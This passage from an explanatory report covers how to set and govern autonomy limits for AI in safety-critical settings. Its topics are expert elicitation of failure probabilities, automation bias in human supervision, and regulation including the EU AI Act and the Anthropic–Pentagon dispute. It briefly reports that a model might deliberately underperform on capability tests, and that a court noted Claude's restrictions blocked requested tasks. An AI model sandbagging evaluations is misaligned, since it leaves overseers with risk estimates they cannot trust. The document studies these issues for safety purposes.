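Claiming a lower failure probability would not help much if the panel's doubt stayed the same. Even 90 per cent confidence in a failure probability of 0.0001 supports a failure probability of only about 0.1. To support 0.1 while allowing for some doubt, the panel could be 95 per cent confident in 0.05 or 91 per cent confident in 0.01.

An expert must be very confident to support a claim of high reliability. To support a failure probability of 0.001 by arguing for 0.0001, they would need to be 99.91 per cent confident in the lower figure. Supporting 0.00001 would take more than 99.999 per cent confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would claim to be so confident or that anyone would believe one who did.

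The worst case is deliberately harsh, because a system that passed many tests is unlikely to fail every time. The company can get a better figure by asking for more points on each expert's distribution. Suppose the panel is 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 0.1 and 99 per cent confident that it is below 0.5. The worst case becomes:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.145

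The extra answer has to be credible. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues also address how to make cautious claims from limited beliefs. They expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge.

Weighting the five reactor experts by performance leaves a doubt of 0.09 and supports a failure probability of about 0.18. Weighting them equally leaves a doubt of 0.17 and supports a failure probability of about 0.25. Both probabilities are too high to justify a credit of 0.1. With the better pressure-relief valve, the AI would need no credit, and the company could instead ask the experts how many dangerous rises the AI itself would cause each year.

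### Writing the operating limit

The company then has to turn the panel's answer into conditions that people or equipment can check. One way is to ask the panel the same question about several settings and allow only the settings that pass.

Suppose a panel estimates the probability that a driverless shuttle would meet its collision target at three speeds. The panel's combined estimate is 0.97 at 15 km/h, 0.92 at 25 km/h and 0.78 at 35 km/h. If the rule requires a probability of at least 0.90, the speed limit would be 25 km/h. Interpolating to set a slightly higher limit would not be justified, because the panel never considered any speed between 25 and 35 km/h and its estimates are hardly precise enough to support such a small difference.

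A hospital could set a dose range the same way. It might ask experts about automatic insulin changes of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, let the software make only the changes that pass, and require a doctor's approval for anything larger.

If the reactor panel passed, the limit might read: "During steady production, with both temperature sensors in agreement, the AI may change the coolant flow by up to 5 per cent every ten minutes. The operator must approve any other change." The experts would need to have judged the system under these exact conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby call a region of safe operation a *viability domain*. A simple guard can enforce its boundaries without calculating confidence in the AI.

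### Shared blind spots and conflicts of interest

Five experts provide much less than five independent opinions if they have all read the same test report. Suppose the panel's answer of 0.91 assumes that the simulator is realistic. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is seriously wrong, and the AI would then miss the reliability target, the probability falls to about 0.82:

0.91 × 0.9 = 0.819

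If nobody on the panel knows about the problem, discussion won't reveal it. Weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions won't either, unless one of those questions happens to expose it. The company should include someone on the panel who has worked with the real sensors, and ask every expert what evidence would change their mind.

Murray and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their own method, which assumes that tests measure an AI model's abilities correctly. If testers did not draw out the model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, all the risk estimates based on those tests would be too low. The researchers expect this possibility could matter more than any other uncertainty in the calculation.

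Experts may also have a stake in the result. Suppose the one who answered 0.95 works for the AI system's supplier. That person may know the software best and do well enough on the calibration questions to get the largest weight. Without that expert, the weighted answer falls from 0.91 to 0.88 and the AI fails the 0.90 rule. A supplier's engineer should explain the system to the panel and answer its questions, but should not give one of the probabilities that decide whether the company may use it.

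Plant managers also have conflicts of interest if their bonuses depend on output, and operators who fear being replaced might have them too. The company should record these interests before the elicitation starts. Good calibration scores show that someone can judge probabilities well, but that person may still be biased on a question where they have money at stake.

### Should disagreement lower the limit?

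Disagreement should usually make a limit stricter, but the calculation may already account for it. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor who considers 0.003 the most likely value for a failure probability. If the assessor is fairly sure, the average over all possible values is 0.004. If the assessor is much less sure, the average rises to 0.01, because the failure probability could be many times higher than 0.003 but cannot be below zero.

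Disagreement within a panel can have the same effect. If the company uses the average failure probability from the combined distribution, a wide spread of opinions tends to raise it, and applying a further penalty could count the same doubt twice. If the company uses the median or the most likely value, it may miss the doubt almost entirely. The reactor panel's median of 0.90 would be the same if the most pessimistic expert had answered 0.10 instead of 0.60.

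The reason experts disagree also matters. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system in four phases, which included requests for more information and a Delphi discussion. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90 per cent confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but its average estimate was still about 0.01. A company with such a panel should find out what the doubters know before it averages their estimates with the others'.

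If the fifth reactor expert said 0.60 because they misunderstood something about the trip, discussion could settle it. If they said it because the temperature sensors drift in hot weather, the company should test the AI with drifting sensors or forbid its use in those conditions. That would reduce the risk more directly than lowering the panel's average by a few points.

When the evidence is mostly expert opinion and compliance with a development process, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest reducing the claim heavily, for instance by two safety integrity levels, or a factor of 100. They also propose that assessors raise their confidence as far as reasonably practicable, through more testing or an independent line of argument. This could justify a better claim without changing the system, because it would rule out some of the worst possibilities.

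### Elicited AI limits have not been tested against outcomes

No published study appears to have tested limits based on expert judgement for AI systems against the systems' later failures or accidents. The large comparisons of methods for weighting experts' judgements cover other subjects, such as food-borne disease and ice sheets. They also score experts on calibration questions, because researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions that prompted a study.

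In one of their useful checks, Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that the expert was paying attention, but not that the other nine were right. The researchers say there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, and that rapid changes in AI make cause and effect hard to separate. They hope to publish predictions before studies of how much AI helps attackers, then compare the predictions with the results.

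The chemical company could do something similar on a small scale. While the AI is still limited to proposing coolant changes, each expert could predict how many of its next 500 proposals would send the temperature outside its safe range in a simulation. These predictions would serve as calibration questions about the actual system, and the results might show that the whole panel was overconfident. The results would still provide little evidence about rare emergencies, so the company would need to keep the trip and the relief valve even if all five experts predicted the number correctly.

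## Does human supervision justify giving a system more autonomy?

Human supervision can justify giving an AI system more autonomy only to the extent that the supervisor catches its mistakes. In several experiments, people missed more than half of the mistakes. A company should therefore measure how many mistakes its own supervisors catch before it relies on supervision in a safety argument.

Human supervision can justify giving an AI system more autonomy only if the supervisor can stop its bad decisions. For example, a company might let a mediocre system control a nuclear reactor's coolant because an operator is watching it. This seems to avoid the difficulty of proving that the system itself is reliable. But the operator has to see each bad decision, recognize that it is wrong, have time to act, and be willing to overrule the system.

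### The arithmetic of supervision

The share of demands that end in an uncorrected error is:

AI error rate × (1 − share of errors the supervisor catches)

If the AI errs on 10 per cent of demands and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of the errors, 1 per cent get through:

0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01

If the supervisor catches only 40 per cent, 6 per cent get through:

0.10 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06

Suppose the reactor's AI would cause five dangerous temperature rises a year if nobody were watching, and nothing else causes any. With a trip that fails once in 10,000 demands, the plant can tolerate one dangerous rise a year. An operator who catches 90 per cent of the AI's errors reduces the number to 0.5 a year, which is acceptable, but one who catches 40 per cent reduces it only to three, which is three times the limit.

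Updating the AI can also change the share of its errors that operators catch. People check less when a system is nearly always right, an effect that Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, calls learned carelessness. Suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, but operators catch only 40 per cent of errors instead of 90 because they check less. Then 1.2 per cent of demands end in an uncorrected error, up from 1 per cent before the update.

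Supervisors may also err on the same cases as the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen and some without. When the AI was wrong but the doctors could not see its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched its mistake 38.8 per cent of the time. Doctors like these could therefore catch at most about 61 per cent of the AI's errors, even if it had no influence on them.

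When the doctors could see the wrong suggestions, they agreed with 55.8 per cent of them, although this difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant still raised the share of consultations in which the doctor included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three, from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Noticing an error

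*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a well-known demonstration from breast screening, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard set of categories. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

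The last column of this table combines the results for right and wrong suggestions, assuming that 30 per cent of suggestions are wrong, as in the set of 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

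The suggestions alone were wrong 30 per cent of the time, and even the very experienced radiologists barely improved on that. They corrected some wrong suggestions but also rejected some right ones, and the simple formula for supervision leaves out those rejections.

The problem is probably smaller in real clinics than in the experiment, because clinical AI systems make far fewer errors and a radiologist's mistake can harm a patient. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it did not measure how much worse the radiologists performed with wrong suggestions than they would have alone.

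*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment that did make that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. They also looked less often and for less time at the cases the AI had wrongly passed, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A hospital that tested its readers without AI could therefore badly overestimate how well they would supervise it. However, the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

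Experience may help more with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable both with and without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that the AI's false alarms don't affect experts.

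### Understanding that the answer is wrong

A supervisor may find a wrong answer convincing even after reading it carefully. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with serious errors in three of the cases.

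The doctors did not have to use the AI recommendations, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The lower score includes three cases without planted errors, so the effect on the other three was probably larger than the 11.6-point gap between the two groups.

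Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. Stein describes a randomised study across 13 US states in which accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points.

People who check a system's outputs one case at a time cannot see some of its errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a whole population.

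### Time and willingness to overrule

When a system acts quickly, its human supervisor may have too little time to notice and correct an error. If a wrong coolant change causes a runaway reaction within one minute, a reactor operator who notices the change after two minutes is too late to prevent it. Catch rates from tests without time pressure therefore do not apply to emergencies.

People may also defer to a machine when they had intended not to. Stein describes flight simulator experiments in which pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

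In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Patriot missile system wrongly classified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as threats, and its operators fired on them, killing three people. According to Stein, a later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the classifications and traced that trust to the system's development, training and organisational culture, not only to the crews.

Reported trust can be as misleading as stated intentions. In one experiment that Fike and colleagues reviewed, people's reported trust in an AI system fell more than their reliance on it after they saw it make errors. People may attribute an error to a temporary cause, or keep using a system they doubt because checking takes effort. Yet *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that subjective measures, such as trust and users' perceptions,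 were the most common.

### Slow review has different risks

Supervision should be easier when there is no hurry. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) argues that engineers using AI for maintenance have more time to analyse its output than operators controlling a plant do.

Stein accepts that extra time helps but warns that slow work has its own risks. Over months or years, reviewers of long safety documents may get used to accepting an AI system's summaries. They may take the absence of a warning to mean there is no problem, and lose the skill to find problems themselves. There is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation because AI-assisted review is new there.

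Rapid control at least gives quick feedback. If the operator accepts a bad coolant change, the temperature rises and the trip acts. But if a reviewer accepts a safety document that leaves out a hazard, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

Adding reviewers may not help much. In experiments that Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that someone else has checked. Two people who each catch 40 per cent of errors would together catch 64 per cent if they caught errors independently, but that assumption may not hold.

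### Where people and AI work well together

The best evidence for supervised AI comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two human readers, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, which suggests that AI-supported reading found more cancers without missing more of the dangerous ones.

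In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI prompts raised the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

In both trials the task was narrow, and the AI pointed to a specific place a doctor could inspect. Sánchez suggests that much of the benefit came from the output being easy to check. Checking an open-ended diagnosis can take almost as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez's explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits other evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

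These trials show that doctors with AI can do better than doctors without it. They do not show how many AI errors the doctors caught, or that the AI could safely have had more authority. For the reactor, they support using AI to point out an unusual sensor reading that the operator can compare with a second thermometer, but they are much weaker evidence for letting the AI move the valve.

### Does using AI make supervisors less skilled?

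A supervisor who seldom does the task unaided may get worse at it. In a 2025 study from Poland, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. If the share of errors a reactor operator catches fell by the same proportion, from 90 to 71 per cent, almost three times as many errors would get through.

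The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so patients or working conditions may also have changed between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A more recent Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, which was not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while using AI. Their rate afterwards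 was 36.3 per cent, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, it was about the same as at the start.

The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two studies counted different kinds of growth and three of the seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The chemical company should test its operators without the AI from time to time rather than assume either result applies to them.

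### Remedies for over-reliance

The effect of **training** on reliance on faulty AI advice is unclear. Training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial, and because they had all taken the same course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Stein reports that aviation training works better when people experience deliberate automation failures than when they only hear that failures are possible, though some bias remains even then.

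Showing uncertainty has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial reported in 2026, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

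The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors were in effect getting extra opinions as well as a measure of uncertainty. The trial does not separate the effects of the two. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a dangerous answer.

Explanations have been less effective. In the US study that Stein describes, clinicians who saw biased AI advice without explanations were 11.3 points less accurate than with no AI. Those who also saw explanations were 9.1 points less accurate, which was not significantly better.

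Requiring supervisors to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is meant to stop that answer from shaping their thinking. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Those who judged each case first scored 82 per cent, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. The difference was not significant, and both groups beat the 75 per cent that clinicians scored with conventional resources. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better.

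The researchers did not plant any errors, so this doesn't show that independent judgement is useless for catching them. When the AI is usually right, seeing its answer early can raise the average score even if that makes the AI's rare mistakes harder to catch. Everett and colleagues also found that the AI seemed to copy the clinicians. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, but 3 per cent when the AI did. A company that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the operator's answer from the AI, as well as the AI's answer from the operator.

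Personal accountability may also help. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while having to comply with procedures did not give the same protection.

Planted errors are a good way to measure supervision. Stein recommends them but gives no figure for how much they improve it. The chemical company could mix bad coolant proposals with real ones and have software block any planted proposal the operator accepted. By the formula for failure-free tests, the operators would have to catch 29 independent planted errors in a row to support a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

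The planted errors should be rare, since frequent ones would keep the operators unusually alert. If the AI made a proposal every ten minutes and one in 50 contained a planted error, planting 29 errors would take about ten days of continuous operation. The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, so the company should include subtle sensor faults as well as obviously wrong settings.

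### Keeping a person without relying on them

In nuclear regulators' four-region model, an AI system with high autonomy and high stakes stays in region 4 even if a person supervises it. Stein notes that the US nuclear regulator's guidance on human factors also calls for a demonstration that operators can take manual control when automation fails. Five radiology societies say in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies question whether a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

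Removing the person would create other problems. Bye argues that people must stay in the loop because some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong, and cites the Boeing 737 Max accidents as an example of what can happen when designers trust technology too much. An operator might smell a leak that no sensor can detect, or improvise when two pumps fail in a way nobody planned for. To keep decisions accountable, Stein recommends naming the person responsible for each judgement, because otherwise responsibility can be spread so widely across the team, the procedure and the AI that nobody is accountable.

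These are good reasons to keep an operator, but not to assume that the operator will catch 90 per cent of the AI's mistakes. The company can keep the operator for unexpected events and still base its safety argument on the trip and the relief valve. It should count supervision as a safeguard only against errors that operators have caught in realistic tests with enough time to act. The same distinction matters for safety drivers in self-driving cars and for laws that require human oversight.

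Until it has such results, the company should require the operator's approval for every coolant change. Approval protects only against wrong actions, since a distracted operator could also miss a rise that the AI failed to report.

The operator also needs enough to do. Bye doubts that people who have spent a long time only monitoring a system can still step in. He suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators a random mixture of good and bad AI advice to keep them active. Nobody appears to have tested this in a control room, and it could teach operators to ignore good warnings. It would be safer to keep operators in practice with regular shifts in which they control the coolant without AI.

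## Who sets the limits, and who can change them?

In most safety-critical industries, the company that operates an AI system proposes how far people may rely on it and is responsible for the result, and a regulator accepts or rejects the proposal. Nobody who benefits from a higher limit should be able to approve it alone. Lowering a limit should be much easier than raising one. For example, a reactor operator who sees an AI system behaving strangely should be able to stop it without asking anyone.

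### The division of roles

Five parties can have a say in a limit:

| Party | What it decides | In the reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the system is for, and where it is known to fail | The supplier says the AI is only for steady production with two working sensors |
| Operating company | Which limit to propose | The chemical company proposes letting the AI change the coolant flow by up to 5 per cent |
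| Independent assessor | Whether the company's argument holds up | Engineers with no stake in the project look for errors in the safety case |
| Regulator | Whether to accept the limit | The safety regulator accepts it, refuses it or adds conditions |
| Legislature | What nobody may do, whatever the evidence | A law forbids running such a reactor without a hard-wired trip |

The developer knows the model best but may never have seen the plant. The company that runs the plant knows it well, but profits from running it harder. The regulator gains nothing from extra output, although it knows less about both the model and the plant.

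When the parties set different limits, it is sensible to apply the lowest. If the supplier says its AI may move the valve but the regulator accepts only proposals, the AI may only propose. Any party can then lower the limit, but raising it requires the agreement of everyone whose own limit is below the new one. EASA's guidance for aircraft, permits for driverless vehicles and approvals for medical devices all give a regulator this power to refuse.

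### UK nuclear sites: the company makes the case

A company that holds a British nuclear site licence must write a safety case that identifies the conditions and limits needed for safe operation. ONR assesses the case. The company bears the burden of proof, so ONR can refuse an unconvincing case without proving that the AI is dangerous.

In 2026, ONR published the findings of a seven-month *regulatory sandbox*, in which regulators and companies worked out how to assure a new technology before wider deployment. More than 20 people from ten organisations took part, including Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield and the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station. They held technical workshops on four industry examples of AI that interprets images. ONR concluded that Britain's rules, which specify outcomes rather than methods, are well suited to AI, and that the safety of each use depends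 on its design and implementation.

These findings are not a formal regulatory position. ONR says an independent regulatory team will make any future decisions about AI in the nuclear sector. This separation matters because inspectors who have spent months helping a company develop an idea may find it harder to reject. The findings also came from discussions in which several participants had an interest in a favourable answer. The rules will face a better test when ONR has to accept or refuse a real safety case that depends on AI.

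### The EU AI Act

In the EU, legislators have decided much of the risk tiering themselves. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows how the AI Act now reads. An AI system can be high-risk in two ways:

- **Products (Annex I).** The system is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.
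- **Listed uses (Annex III).** The system has one of the uses on a list. The list includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Broadly, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or that endangers people or property if it fails.

Whether an AI system in the reactor counts as high-risk depends on these lists. Pressure equipment is among the Annex I products, so an AI safety device sold as part of the vessel could be high-risk. But Annex III does not mention chemical manufacturing, so an AI controller that the company built itself and added to an existing reactor might fall outside the high-risk class, even though its failure could kill someone. Other safety laws would still apply, but a company should do its own risk assessment rather than rely on the Act's categories.

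For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

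These are reasonable duties, but a company that meets them would still have to measure how many of the AI's errors its operators catch.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For Annex I products, this check follows the law that already covers the product and often involves an outside body. For most Annex III uses, including infrastructure, providers assess their own systems, so a company that sells AI for controlling a city's water supply can assess its own product. This is the weakest part of the Act's division of roles, because a mistake in such a system could harm many more people than a mistake in most products that need an outside check.

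None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The same regulation takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime. According to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. Makers of AI-controlled machines will therefore face similar requirements under a different law.

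### Military approval

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so armed forces largely set their own limits. The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. They require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment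 at the second.

Some weapons are exempt from this review. For example, a ship's defences that an operator supervises may fire on incoming missiles automatically, because the attack might come too fast for a person to approve each shot.

The definitions therefore determine who has to approve a weapon, because a project team that can describe its weapon as semi-autonomous can avoid the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and calls for tighter definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader change, treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

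CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. Experts told Breaking Defense that the previous revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new restrictions on developing autonomous weapons.

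The UK Ministry of Defence's equivalent for AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in 2024. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who answers for that part's use of AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. In both countries, the people who approve a system work for the organisation that wants to use it. The reviewers may be independent of the project team, but they are not an outside regulator.

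### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also set limits, but customers may reject them. The AI company Anthropic supplied its model Claude to US defence agencies on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

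Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk. The effects went well beyond weapons. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commission refused because of the president's order, not because of a finding about nuclear safety.

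Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control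 over lawful uses creates uncertainty for military operations that depend on its product.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The court also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another supplier.

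On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion of Claude. The judges considered a 2018 law on supply chain security. In *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

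The courts' technical points are compatible, because a deployed model may still refuse some tasks as a result of its training even if the supplier may be unable to change it. Their conclusions about retaliation and fair process are much harder to reconcile, even after accounting for the different laws.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest the law was aimed at different threats. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States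 Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Neither case was about whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. A supplier is well placed to judge that because it has trained and tested the model. It should be able to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. But the supplier's contract should not be the only limit, because the customer can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If Congress wants a limit that applies to every supplier, it has to pass a law.

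The Pentagon's concern about real-time permission is also reasonable. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval, and neither can a reactor operator in an emergency. The supplier and the customer should agree on the limits before anyone uses the system.

Under the AI Act, a civilian customer can use an AI system for a purpose its supplier did not intend. If the new purpose turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, the customer takes on the provider's legal duties and has to show that the new use meets the Act's requirements.

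### Should the person who benefits be able to raise the limit?

Suppose the reactor's production manager earns a bonus for higher output and expects to stay in the job for three years. If the plant meets its target of one burst vessel in 10,000 years, the chance of an accident in that time is about 0.03 per cent:

3 years × 0.0001 per year = 0.0003

If the manager gives the AI too much authority and makes accidents ten times as likely, the chance of one is still only about 0.3 per cent. The manager would almost certainly collect the bonus and leave without seeing an accident. The manager therefore won't learn from experience that the limit was too high. So somebody who does not share in the bonus should have to approve any increase.

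Complete separation also has a drawback, because a safety manager who gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for preventing them might refuse every increase, including one that would make the plant safer. The approver should see evidence about the accidents the AI could prevent as well as those it could cause. In the chemical company, the production manager could propose an increase, and a safety manager who reports to a different director could decide whether to approve it. Any increase that affects the safety case should also go to the regulator.

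Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. In the amended Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the bodies that assess conformity must be independent of the provider and cannot help design the systems they assess. But a provider can usually choose which body to use, and a body known for refusing applications might lose business. Having the regulator assign the assessor would remove this incentive to approve.

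### Shortages of expertise

An independent regulator still needs people who understand AI. A main lesson of ONR's sandbox concerned the skills needed to develop and assess AI systems, and ONR is investing in more training for its inspectors. The government fund behind the project offers up to £3.6 million, shared among several regulators. The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI, but it cannot guarantee that authorities will find such people.

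A regulator without enough experts may refuse good applications or, more dangerously, accept an argument it can't properly check. Putting the burden of proof on the company reduces the second risk if inspectors are willing to refuse an argument they don't understand. It also gives companies a reason to prefer simple safeguards, such as the trip, which inspectors can check without AI expertise.

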